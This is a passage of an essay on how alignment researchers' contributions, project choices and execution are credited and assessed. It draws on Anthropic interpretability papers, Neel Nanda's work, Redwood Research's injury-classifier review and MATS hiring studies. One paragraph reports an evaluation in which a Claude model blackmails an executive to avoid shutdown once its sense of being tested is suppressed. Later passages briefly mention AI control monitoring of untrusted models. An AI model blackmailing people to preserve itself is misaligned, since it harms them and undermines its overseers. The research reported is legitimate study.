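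The paper also contained an execution error. To measure how strongly one head feeds another, the team needed the size of a product of weight matrices. Someone sped up the calculation by reordering the product, which preserves its eigenvalues but not the measure of size the team wanted. The wrong quantity happened to pick out induction heads especially well. Correcting the error changed one diagram, where two of the induction heads turned out to rely on an additional head, but the main finding stood.

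"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) examined why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The team trained a very small network to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more features than it had dimensions, with occasional interference between them. This is called superposition, an older idea that the team traced to work on word meanings by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues.

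One result in this paper shows how ideas and experiments alternated. Elhage noticed that, as he varied the set-up, the number of dimensions per stored feature tended to stick at particular values. Olah then defined a dimensionality for each feature:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here W_i is the direction that the network gives to feature i, and Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions along one dimension each score 1/(1+1), or ½. Elhage and Nicholas Schiefer used this measure to work out the regular shapes that the features formed. Elhage's observation came first, Olah's definition made it precise, and the later experiments depended on both. The paper's description of the basic results, "Chris suggested the toy model and Nelson ran the experiments", divides the labour cleanly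 but covers only the first step.

### From engineering credits to credits for ideas

Elhage had substantial engineering credits in 2021. He created Garcon, software that let the team inspect the insides of models of any size, and built the small models that the paper analysed. In 2022 the authors credited him with several discoveries and with recognising the potential importance of "enumerative safety", the hope that a complete list of a model's features would let people rule out certain kinds of behaviour. He also had some credit for ideas in 2021, so the change is one of degree.

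Tom Henighan is a clearer case. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) credits him with training infrastructure and managing the computing cluster, but not with theory. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) lists him among the people who developed the theory, and he and Olah later added a short follow-up on when features form the cleanest shapes. Henighan had already been first author of a 2020 OpenAI paper on how the performance of generative models improves with scale, so the change in credits doesn't show that an engineer learned to develop research ideas in a year. A contribution statement describes someone's job on one project, and people with a wider range sometimes take the job that needs doing. Olah also did implementation work, writing visualisation software for the 2021 paper and running the 2022 experiments on when superposition appears.

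The 2022 and 2026 papers have no authors in common, but two papers published in between link them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted readable features from a one-layer transformer using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Olah is the last author and the corresponding author. Olah is also an author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps of a commercial model, but the corresponding author is Joshua Batson. Batson, Jack Lindsey and Wes Gurnee are all on the 2026 paper, where Olah appears only in the acknowledgements, for organisational leadership.

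The new method in 2026 was the Jacobian lens. For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, it finds the internal direction that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to output that word later. Researchers can use these directions to see which words the model is disposed to produce at a given moment, even if they never appear. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these readable contents to the thoughts that people can describe and deliberately use. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It said the scenario was a test in 71% of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. After the team removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it said the scenario was a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

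The paper credits Gurnee and Lindsey with conceiving the method, and Mateusz Piotrowski and Gurnee with its first implementation. Gurnee also has credits for the early experiments and some of the interactive tools. Piotrowski built the infrastructure for computing the lens efficiently, and Ben Thompson and David Abrahams trained the autoencoders. Gurnee was already a researcher in 2023, when, as a doctoral student, he was first author of the interpretability paper *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which Nanda co-authored. Olah's agenda reached him at least partly from outside Anthropic.

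Engineers deserve more of the credit than the table suggests. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already described how one might recover features from superposition after training, and called it a fairly standard problem in sparse coding. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at the company Conjecture tried a sparse autoencoder soon afterwards. It recovered the true features almost exactly in an artificial dataset but gave inconclusive results on a small language model, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or undertrained. Anthropic's team got the approach to work on a one-layer model in 2023 and on a large commercial one in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). A member of the team later said that this last paper would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers. The general idea was public in 2022, and much of the difference between the inconclusive and successful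 results was in execution.

### Agenda-setter or Iterator?

Two informed descriptions of Olah conflict. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, by Charlie Rogers-Smith, counts both Olah and Christiano as agenda-setters. A 2024 report for MATS by yams, Jones and colleagues instead lists Christiano as a Connector, someone who chooses experiments based on original theoretical models, and Olah as an Iterator, a strong empiricist who works through fast feedback from experiments. It also lists Nanda as an Iterator.

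The guide classifies people by what their work did for the field, and the case for Olah is strong by that test. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of the 2022 paper, and the OpenAI pair included Jeffrey Wu from the human-feedback papers. The Conjecture team took its project from the paper's list of possible solutions. Olah's group had invited comments from these researchers, who had already seen early results, so they are not a random sample of the field. But the replications were done independently, without the team's code. The replications matter more than usual because much of Olah's work appeared in a journal he co-founded or on his own team's website.

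yams and colleagues classify people by how they decide what to do next. They describe experienced Iterators as people who navigate by intuition, predict how experiments will turn out and act on results without first formalising them. Much of Olah's record fits this too. He found induction heads by examining models, ran experiments himself and built tools for looking at data. His claims about features and circuits started from years of inspecting particular neurons, whereas Christiano started from a written proposal.

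The same person can be an agenda-setter by the first test and an Iterator by the second. The 2021 contribution statement has evidence for both, since it credits Olah with foundational ideas and with an experimental discovery. I think the guide's label tells a committee more about his problem selection, and the MATS label more about how he arrives at problems. Neither source is a study of his record. The guide offers him as an example, and MATS based its report on 31 anonymous interviews about what safety organisations need. According to a footnote in the report, few people fit purely into one category, including those the report names.

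MATS says in its report that Iterators can develop strong research taste through experiments. The disagreement would do harm if a reader took "Iterator" to mean someone who works on questions chosen by others. MATS doesn't use the word that way, and Olah would be a poor example of such a person.

### Nanda's projects after leaving

Neel Nanda is second author of the 2021 paper. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, he calls it the "coolest" paper he has worked on. He graduated in mathematics from Cambridge in 2020 and had planned to work in finance before he tried alignment. At Anthropic he analysed toy models with Olah, improved the team's understanding of attention heads and made the draft easier to follow. These credits show good execution and some original thinking, but Olah led the project, so a reader can't tell from them which questions Nanda would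 have picked on his own.

Nanda left Anthropic and began independent research, first on grokking, which researchers at OpenAI had noticed in small networks trained on arithmetic. Such a network sometimes memorises its examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly starts getting them right. Nanda wanted to know what changed inside. He trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, and worked out the algorithm it had learned.

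The network treated each number as a rotation. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 gives 2. To combine the rotations, the network used trigonometric identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

in which x and y are the angles for the two inputs. Nanda could find the cosine and sine terms in the network's weights and activity, and its products of those terms. He and his co-authors then tracked the algorithm during training. It formed gradually, well before performance on new examples jumped, and the jump came when the network shed its memorised answers. A change that looked sudden from outside had been under way for some time.

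Nanda posted a first version with Tom Lieberum in August 2022. Lawrence Chan, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, joined them as co-authors of the later paper, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Since Steinhardt was not a co-author of the first version, it is unlikely that a supervisor set the question. Nanda took the agenda from Olah's group and the puzzle from OpenAI, but decided for himself that the agenda would help to explain the puzzle. That is evidence of problem selection at the project level, which his work at Anthropic could not provide.

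Leaving also showed how much Nanda had relied on Anthropic's engineering. Without Garcon, he found the public tools so frustrating that he wrote his own, TransformerLens, which other researchers adopted widely. We can learn little from the library about his choice of research questions, but it is evidence that he could execute without the team's infrastructure and had spotted a need many other people shared.

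A second project tested Olah's view that networks represent features as directions, and could have shown it to be wrong. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, and his colleagues had trained a transformer on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that it kept track of the board, though nobody had taught it the rules. A small classifier with a hidden layer could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, but a simpler linear one could not. This seemed to count against Olah's view. Olah suggested that the model might be using different features from the ones the researchers were looking for.

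Nanda had independently reached the same conclusion, and he tested it. The linear classifier worked once he had it distinguish the current player's colour from the opponent's, rather than black from white. When he edited the model's activity along those directions, it made moves that were legal on the edited board. Olah had made his prediction when the evidence pointed the other way, so its success is better evidence of his judgement than an explanation after the fact would have been. For Nanda, this was a second self-chosen project with a clear result, though still within the agenda he learned at Anthropic.

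By 2023 he was at Google DeepMind and had mentored nine people at once through MATS. One of those projects extended the modular-addition work to other mathematical groups, so other researchers were working on questions that came out of his. In the interview with The Inside View, he describes three ways of working: trying to confirm a hypothesis, trying to break it, and exploring a confusing system without much of a plan. He says the last has been the most productive for him. This is his own account, but it suggests that he chooses individual experiments more out of curiosity than to follow a fixed programme.

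In 2025 Nanda publicly revised his view of the field's most ambitious goal, understanding a network so completely that one could be confident how it would behave. He no longer expected interpretability to achieve this, and argued for using partial understanding alongside other safety methods. The goal is close to the "enumerative safety" that his former colleagues had hoped for in 2022. They have become cautious too, and the 2026 authors decline to claim that monitoring a model with their lens would be enough to catch every dangerous plan. Nanda's revision doesn't settle whether the original goal was a good choice, but it adds to his record a judgement about the whole agenda that he can't simply have inherited from the group that trained him.

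## Redwood Research's injury classifier: a team reviews its own choice of project

Nanda changed his mind about a whole agenda. Redwood Research, a non-profit that started in 2021, has publicly reviewed a single project in much more detail. Its team built a filter meant to stop a story-writing language model from ever describing an injury. The filter fell well short, and four months after the paper came out the lead author published an account of what had gone wrong. He criticised the task, the methods and the way the team had announced its results, so problem selection and execution are easier to tell apart here than in the earlier cases.

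### The filter and its results

Daniel Ziegler, first author of OpenAI's 2019 language-model paper, led the Redwood team. The project addressed one of the two difficulties Christiano had expected with RLHF, failures that happen too fast to correct. Ziegler told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that even with a perfect way of judging actions, checking every one would take too many resources, so a deployed system has to avoid disaster without supervision.

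In 2022, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues reported on a small-scale version of this problem in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence added an injury, and if the estimate was too high, the system drew another sentence. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a powerful AI system might cause. Ziegler told Filan that academic work on similar problems might reach 50% reliability under deliberate attack, but his team wanted as many nines as possible (99.9%, 99.99% and beyond).

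According to the acknowledgements, Christiano "originally proposed this project", so the origin of the problem is clearer here than in the four feedback papers. Yudkowsky (2021), a senior researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an outside opinion in October 2021, seven months before the paper, so the results can't have influenced it. He called the problem "genuinely interesting" and pointed out that violence had nothing to do with the research, since a filter against characters speaking aloud would pose basically the same problem.

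The team used adversarial training: looking for inputs on which a model fails and training the model on them. The classifier first learned from about 166,000 labelled snippets. In three more rounds, the team collected descriptions of injuries that the classifier had missed and trained a new version on them. Contractors wrote the first set by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased it to make the second, and contractors wrote the third with software that suggested changes. People had to confirm the labels because no program can reliably tell whether a sentence describes an injury.

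The team tested the four classifiers on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The final classifier missed two, as did the first, which had no adversarial training. All four were so cautious that they rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but people still preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Adversarial training did make the classifier harder to fool deliberately. With the software, contractors took 26 minutes on average to find an injury the classifier missed, up from 13, and without it they took 44 minutes, up from 20.

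A test of this size could not have shown the reliability the team hoped for. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n snippets, we can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. For 100,000 snippets that is 3 in 100,000, which is enough to claim 99.99% reliability but not 99.999%. Two failures are also too few to rank the classifiers, because a classifier averaging anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 failures per test could plausibly produce two.

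### The team's criticisms, by type

In September 2022, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, reviewed the project for the team. He wrote that the team had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. Random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training had not made them rarer. After publication, a team member took about 40 minutes to construct an example of a blatant injury that the classifier rated as 99.9% safe.

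The task let the classifier fail by accident. It passed some injuries because it did not understand the sentence, so a larger model would have scored better without teaching the team much about alignment. The team worries most about catastrophes that require skill, such as an AI hacking into the data centre where it runs. An AI capable of that should find it easy to avoid if it has the right incentives. The review therefore proposed counting only vividly described injuries, which a weak model would almost never write.

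Some of these concerns predate the paper. In its 2021 plan, the team did not count a missed injury as a failure if the story-writing model had not understood the injury either, but in the paper the team counted every miss. While the work was under way, Christiano wrote that an honest mistake differs from deliberate harm. He guessed that the differences made the project about half as useful, but noted that he might be biased, since he had proposed the project and sat on Redwood's board.

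The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final version of the software. Many contractors found a simple trick that worked and kept repeating it. The classifier may have learned to spot the telltale signs of their examples without becoming more robust overall. In its review, the team recommends collecting examples in many small batches and retraining after each, so that old tricks stop working.

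**Execution.** The classifier failed to learn from the expensive examples the team had collected. When the team checked after publication, the classifier still rated more than 99% of the held-out examples from the last round as more likely safe than not, although most of them contained injuries. This routine check would have been more useful before publication. The classifier had only 304 million parameters and about 6,000 such examples to learn from. The paper also reports a smaller mistake, a misunderstanding with a vendor that removed the "unsure" option from the test labels.

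**Presentation.** In its review, the team said that the tone of the blog post announcing the results was too positive, and it added a note to the post. According to the post, finding one failure by labelling random snippets would cost about $10,000, whereas a contractor with the software could find one for about $8. A reader objected that contractors without the software would also do far better than random sampling, and the team agreed. When the team later compared contractors with and without the software, the software cut the average time to find a failure by only about 35% on the first classifier and 41% on the last. The team still thought that the software would help much more with blatant failures.

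The paper presents it as good news that adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack "without affecting in-distribution performance", meaning its performance on ordinary snippets. This was a benefit, since training on strange examples could have made the classifier worse at ordinary ones. The review treats the same result as a disappointment because the team had hoped for fewer failures on ordinary snippets too, a hope the paper doesn't mention.

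### Criticisms that fit more than one type

The instructions to contractors are hard to label as a mistake of project choice or of execution. The team asked contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so the contractors wrote ambiguous cases, such as a remark hinting that someone had been hurt the day before. As a result, the classifier hardly ever trained on the blatant failures that mattered most. This looks like a mistake of execution, because the team could have fixed it by asking for severe injuries. But there were so many ambiguous cases because the task defined injury broadly, and a narrower task would have left contractors less room for them.

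The decision to stop at a filter also fits two types. The 2021 plan had a second step, training the story-writing model itself to avoid injuries. The team dropped it after deciding that a filter would provide most of the benefit with almost no overhead. That was a decision about approach, but in the review, training the story-writing model is half of the proposed fix for accidental failures, so it has become part of the task.

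The choice of task was also partly responsible for the criticism that the team updated its model too rarely. People had to judge what counted as an injury, so every example cost money. The last round gave the team about 3,000 confirmed injuries for training, which at 13 to 26 minutes each would have taken contractors roughly 650 to 1,300 hours. If a program could have checked the examples, frequent retraining would have been cheap. A choice at one of the four levels limits the choices below it, so what looks like poor execution may be a result of the choice of project.

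Ziegler had defended the use of human judges in his interview with Filan a month earlier. He said that the real problem involves fuzzy goals, and that researchers with an automatic checker might be tempted to use it far more often than they could in reality. This is a good argument for including human judgement at some point, though he accepted that research without it is also reasonable. According to dmz, the team's next step was to switch to simple tasks that a program could check, because they would give faster feedback.

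The review also says the project did not demonstrate a negative result. Adversarial training might be unable to reach very high reliability on this kind of problem, or the team might have done it badly, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The invented hiring committee in the first section had the same difficulty interpreting a weak executor's failures.

### An outside critique and the replies

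In 2023 a group of critics posted a long assessment of Redwood on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. They covered its funding, staffing and management as well as its research. They called the failure of the injury project wholly unsurprising. Researchers had tried for almost a decade to make image classifiers robust, and the best still misclassified more than half of a standard set of images after barely visible changes. Redwood had taken on a harder version of the problem, in which an attacker could write anything. The critics thought a more thorough literature review and conversations with specialists could have saved considerable time and money, and they blamed part of the trouble on a shortage of senior machine-learning researchers.

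This sounds like criticism of the choice of problem, and Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood and co-authored Nanda's grokking paper, took it that way. He replied that the failures were "ones of execution and not of problem selection", and that people could call any failed ambitious project obviously doomed in hindsight. Others had advised him against many of his own most successful projects for the same reason. The critics answered that they had not meant to fault the choice of problem, and edited their post to say so. Their complaint was that the team had brought no new idea to a problem on which many others had failed.

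Steinhardt defended the agenda, but his fuller explanation includes a mistake of selection in the project's design. He said the project had pursued two ambitious goals at once, withstanding an attacker who could write anything and using a definition of failure that only people could apply. As he recalled, Redwood mostly cared about the first and had added the second somewhat arbitrarily. He would have started with the simplest task that tested the first. People who call something a failure "of execution" may mean any choice below the level of the agenda, including much of what the first section called taste.

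Another commenter thought that image classifiers were a worse comparison than earlier work at Meta and elsewhere, in which people wrote examples to fool text classifiers. He estimated that perhaps a hundred papers had done something similar before Redwood, but he still considered the area underexplored and was glad that Redwood had tried it. A member of the Redwood project agreed with the comparison. He said that he could fool a Meta model by hand in about ten minutes but had needed the team's software to fool Redwood's. This is one person's experience with one model, but it suggests that the execution was better than the word "failure" implies.

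The complaint about the literature applies to both problem choice and execution, because knowing what others have tried helps a team judge whether a problem is feasible and saves time once the work has started. Steinhardt agreed that unfamiliarity with the literature had later slowed the team down, and said the team spent a few weeks stuck on a version of a known difficulty. But he would not have let a typical machine-learning researcher's doubts about feasibility rule the project out.

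### How far to trust the review

The team called its explanations "informed speculation". It had not yet shown that training on blatant failures or updating the model more often would have worked, and it listed both as questions for its next experiments. So the review is good evidence of what the team did but weaker evidence of which decisions caused the disappointing result.

The team also had a reason to blame execution, because adversarial training would then remain a promising idea, and the review says that the team was still excited about it. The follow-up work partly tested whether the idea was promising, because simpler tasks removed the cost of human judgement. Steinhardt, who advised on that work too, reported that after several months it had made less progress than they wanted, and the team stopped. He thought the team should have been able to make that decision within a month or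 two. The lack of progress makes it somewhat less likely that better execution alone would have rescued the original project, though the team's slowness makes this evidence harder to interpret too. Redwood turned to interpretability, and by 2023 the critics understood that it was moving away from that as well.

The admissions that made the team look worse deserve more trust, because the team had little to gain by saying that its announcement was misleading or that its data did not even amount to a clear negative result. Oliver Habryka later commented on dmz's review, calling the project reasonable and praising the team for not insisting on a positive reading. But his opinion and Steinhardt's are not fully independent of the review, since Ziegler thanks both for detailed feedback on it.

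A reader of the paper could learn that Christiano proposed the problem and that the filter missed two injuries in 2,447. Only the review shows that the team came to think the task was a poor match for the question it cared about, and that the classifier had hardly learned from its last round of training. Texts written before the results help correct for the review's hindsight. In this case, the 2021 plan and Christiano's comments show that people had seen the task's main weakness early on.

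The review contains much less about individuals. The paper has twelve authors, and Ziegler writes "we" about nearly every decision, including the task definition, the contractors' instructions and the size of the model. That is a fair way to describe a team's mistakes, but a committee considering one of the twelve would still have to ask who made which decision and whether anyone argued for a simpler task at the time.

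## What alignment teams look for in a record and what a fellowship shows

A committee considering one of the twelve people on Redwood's paper could ask someone who had worked with that person. Alignment teams do much of their hiring this way. Two rounds of interviews by MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about three months, help explain why.

### Two rounds of interviews

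In the winter and spring of 2024, yams and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting between half an hour and two hours. They spoke to senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, along with some strategists, social scientists and policy experts. They published what they describe as a distilled consensus, so a reader often can't tell how many people held a particular view. They wanted to check the common claim in the field that AI safety is mainly short of research leaders, and found it partly true. Mid-sized organisations did lack leadership, but even they often needed a leader's people skills more than special insight into research.

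For MATS's second round, in the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and wrote up the results. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and Teichman describes the report as a synthesis of impressions. He held fewer interviews about policy and governance jobs than about technical ones.

MATS supplies these employers with staff, so it benefits if people believe a fellowship is a good way to find staff. Both studies also record what employers said they wanted, which may differ from how they choose between applicants.

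### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Of MATS's three types, Connectors choose what to work on from their own theoretical models, and Iterators rely on fast feedback from experiments. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are strongest at managing people and projects or at communicating.

Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, asked Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and managed the 2024 study, whether the field was overinvesting in Iterators. A friend had told Haimes that training so many Iterators was like training paralegals instead of lawyers. Kidd replied that Iterators have strong research taste and use it within an existing paradigm. He had been one himself as a doctoral student in quantum physics, forming and testing new hypotheses with theories others had established. On this account, an Iterator can choose projects, approaches and experiments but usually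 takes the agenda from the field.

In 2024 most employers wanted Iterators.

| Employer or funder | First priority | Second priority | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A long backlog of experiments |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founder already supplies the ideas |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | Managing people and projects gets harder at around 20 staff |
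| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors | They prefer proposals in a few established directions |

MATS inferred the last row from what funders said about proposals. Academics also mainly wanted Iterators, though they valued Connectors more than the companies and small organisations did. In reply to a comment on the report, one of its writers said many interviewees had asked for about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

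Low demand for Connectors doesn't show that choosing problems well has little value. Most small organisations exist because a Connector wanted a team to pursue a particular vision, so the founder already fills that role. A reader of the report compared asking organisations about their demand for Connectors to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most organisations would also make an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas, but they doubted people without such a record. One interviewee said there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

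### Signs of each type

Iterators are the easiest to recognise from their records. Given two postdocs with the same number of years in academia, yams and colleagues would pick the one with substantially more papers or code contributions of equal quality. They would also pick the faster of two applicants with the same score on CodeSignal, a timed programming test. Amplifiers have such varied backgrounds that MATS could name only management experience as a strong sign.

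No interviewee named a CV entry that would identify a Connector. A few thought a measure of general intelligence or the programming test would be enough, but most agreed that the reliable method was extended conversation with several experts in the field, usually over weeks. One advised MATS to interview every applicant who passed a first screen, and expected this to be cheaper and more accurate than tests or written questions. Interviewees also said that Connectors mature by reading widely and arguing regularly with others in the field, and MATS warns that they can take a long time to produce anything useful. Having few publications early in a career is therefore weak evidence that someone chooses problems badly, though people with poor ideas also have few.

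An unsigned analysis, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), allows a partial check of the advice about Iterators. It uses application data and mentors' ratings from several MATS cohorts. It is not on MATS's own website and reads like a working draft, so its figures need more caution than a published study's. One part, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, compares programming scores with admission and with mentors' later ratings. In three cohorts, a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. Among the fellows themselves, the scores were almost unrelated to how mentors rated their work, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in groups of 57 to 71 people. Reviewers' assessments of publication records were the most consistent signal across cohorts.

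The test may still be useful for screening out people who can't program. Mentors rated only people MATS had admitted, and a correlation shrinks when the low scorers are missing. The analyst also looked at scores, whereas the 2024 advice was about speed among people with equal scores. Even so, among people who meet the bar for admission, a good programming score seems to be poor evidence of how someone will do research, and a publication list seems somewhat better.

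Several interviewees at growing organisations wanted an Amplifier who also had strong research vision and taste, but they had noticed that these seemed to be anticorrelated with collaborative skills such as willingness to compromise. The job required the collaborative skills, and existing leaders could supply the vision, so these employers mainly looked for people who were good to work with and knew something about AI safety.

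The pattern may be real, but employers could see it even if the two traits were unrelated. Suppose half of all researchers have strong vision and half, independently, compromise easily. Of 100 people, 25 have both traits, 25 have only vision, 25 only compromise easily, and 25 have neither. If the last 25 never reach an interview, employers meet 50 people with vision, half of whom compromise easily, and 25 people without it, all of whom do. Vision would then seem to make colleagues less willing to compromise, only because the people with neither trait were never interviewed.

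### The shortage of engineers

The best-known case for hiring on execution is *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) by Andy Jones, then an engineer at Anthropic. He argued that GPT-3 was capable enough that it might already have some of the problems people feared in future systems, so safety researchers could run experiments instead of relying only on predictions. Those experiments needed custom software, in projects of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had invested in learning to write it. He wrote that a shortage of great engineers was holding back Anthropic's safety work, and that several other organisations had told him the same.

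Jones thought many engineers stayed away because they imagined researchers building prototypes and handing them over to be tidied up. He said that prototypes now needed serious engineering themselves, so experimenting was an engineering problem from the start. He noted that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. He also said that some of the purest engineers at Anthropic had spent weeks studying learning curves and testing variations on model designs, while one of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a communication protocol. Jones picked these examples, but they fit the contribution statements from Anthropic's interpretability team, which often credit the same people for both software and ideas. The GPT-3 credits also show the limits of his argument, since they attribute some of the main ideas to people other than those two engineers.

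Jones's test for applicants was whether, with a few weeks' work, they could add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in it. This is unusually good evidence of execution, because anyone can read the code and see who wrote it. It is weaker evidence of problem selection, since a library's users have usually noticed what needs fixing. When Jones met engineers in person, he also asked what they thought about AI and the future. A commenter objected that this would favour fluent speakers and that applicants would now rehearse their answers. Jones replied that he meant it only as a test for engineers to apply to themselves.

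The post was also an advertisement, and Jones called it a "long-form pitch for the role" a few days later in a mailing-list message, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*. But the 2024 interviews, with a much wider group of employers, also found that virtually every role at the large companies required very strong software skills.

Four years after Jones, Rohin Shah described a similar shortage at Google DeepMind, where he heads AGI safety and alignment. Shah, who had divided alignment researchers into leads and contributors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that his team had plenty of ideas and knew what it needed to do. The hard part was getting those ideas into Gemini, the company's main AI model. That one model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as running fast, following instructions and speaking many languages, and a change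 that improves safety can unexpectedly damage any of the others. Over the previous year or two, his team's need for people who would do the obvious thing and get it into the model had grown relative to its need for people who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it.

MATS reports that the large companies fill most implementation jobs from their own engineering staff, because nobody can study the work from outside and it takes skills that usually come from years in industry. Someone who does this work well may have few papers to show for it, so publications are poor evidence for or against a candidate.

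Shah added that conceptual ability and research taste still matter in this work, because testing a safety measure requires building a careful evaluation and not tuning the system to it. Other parts of the interview also suggest that choosing problems hasn't become the easy part, even for a team short of implementers. When Wiblin asked which outside research had helped most, Shah named Redwood's work on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers. Shah's team had already planned to monitor its models. Redwood contributed a way to compare monitoring schemes by how safe and how useful they are, and a distinction between models that developers trust and those they don't.

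Shah also recalled that two or three years earlier, people had liked the idea of adding more alignment research to a model's training data to make it better at helping with such research. Opinion had since almost completely reversed. Developers now worried that a model might pick up the role of a malicious AI from this material, or learn how to get round the safeguards it describes. Someone who had quickly done what seemed obvious at the time would have executed well on an idea that Shah's field now mostly rejects.

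Most of the technical organisations interviewed in 2025 still strongly preferred Iterators, but thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years as AI systems took over more of the routine experimental work. In 2024, interviewees' predictions had shown no consistent direction. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, someone replying for MATS said that nobody had formally checked, but that the three types still seemed sound. They added that companies were starting to look for Iterators with extreme research taste, or for people who combined the Iterator and Connector types.

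This forecast doesn't conflict with Shah's account, because he was describing vacancies at the end of 2025. But the supply of researchers has been moving in the other direction. A MATS staff member wrote in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* that the programme places its fellows mostly as Iterators. The share of fellows with a strong Connector disposition seems to have fallen, although the number has probably risen as MATS has grown. If the employers are right, they will soon need better evidence of problem selection than they have needed so far.

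### Why colleagues' opinions count for more than papers

The 2025 interviewees said they hire cautiously because senior people are scarce. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations look for people who need little supervision, and a hiring mistake uses up time they can't spare. They therefore want the strongest evidence available, which according to MATS is having worked with the candidate directly. The next best is an endorsement from a trusted colleague whose standards the employer knows. Both count for more than credentials, interviews or publications.

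A colleague knows things the paper leaves out, such as who proposed the question and how often the supervisor had to step in. But a reference helps only if the person giving it doesn't praise everyone. One complaint in the interviews was that "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employer thinks there is a 50% chance a candidate can work independently. If a professor calls 95% of independent students brilliant, and 90% of the others, the professor's praise raises the employer's estimate only to 51%. If a mentor whose habits the employer knows gives the top mark to 30% of independent researchers and 5% of the others, a top mark is six times as likely for an independent researcher, so it raises the estimate from 50% to 86%.

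A reference can still convey only what the mentor saw, and a fellowship gives a mentor little chance to see someone choose a problem. Kidd told Haimes that MATS relies on a chain of trust. For one summer programme, 275 mentors applied, about 30 expert advisers reviewed them, and MATS turned down roughly 80%. The accepted mentors then chose the fellows. According to *Applying to MATS*, fellows usually work out their project with their mentor in the early weeks. MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes one large stream in which mentors pitch projects to fellows, who may also pitch their own. These fellows usually finish with a first-author or joint first-author paper. By the time that paper comes out, several experts may have endorsed its topic without the fellow having chosen it.

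Teichman's interviewees said that a three-month project was often too short to tell independent researchers from people who execute well only under close supervision. In twelve weeks a fellow has time to choose only one project, usually with the mentor's help. Mentors also correct mistakes early, in frequent meetings. A fellow who would have spent two months on a dead end is redirected in the second week and ends up with the same paper as one who would have noticed the problem alone. This criticism applies to MATS's own format, so it is probably sincere.

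According to MATS, about three-quarters of fellows continue into an extension of six to twelve months, when a mentor may see them choose another project. To get the extension, fellows submit a research plan explaining which danger from AI the project addresses and how it would help. Kidd said that the plan counts for more than anything except the mentor's opinion, and that MATS also uses it when employers ask whom to hire. Former fellows graded the plans from the cohort covered by *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* and gave a median of 76 out of 100. A good plan shows that a fellow can justify a project, which is part of problem selection, but the mentor may have suggested the project.

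Haimes had met one or two former fellows who had strong technical skills but were weaker than he wanted at forming hypotheses and testing them rigorously. Kidd replied that mentors differ a lot in how much they teach this, and that MATS's results depend more on which fellows it chooses than on their training. He thought people mostly develop taste by making many attempts and seeing which ones work.

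Some employers in the 2025 interviews wanted to watch candidates for longer in realistic conditions. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. A four-week trial can show how someone works with a particular team and its code, but it is unlikely to show whether they can find a good problem unaided. An employer who needs that independence would do better with the longer period.

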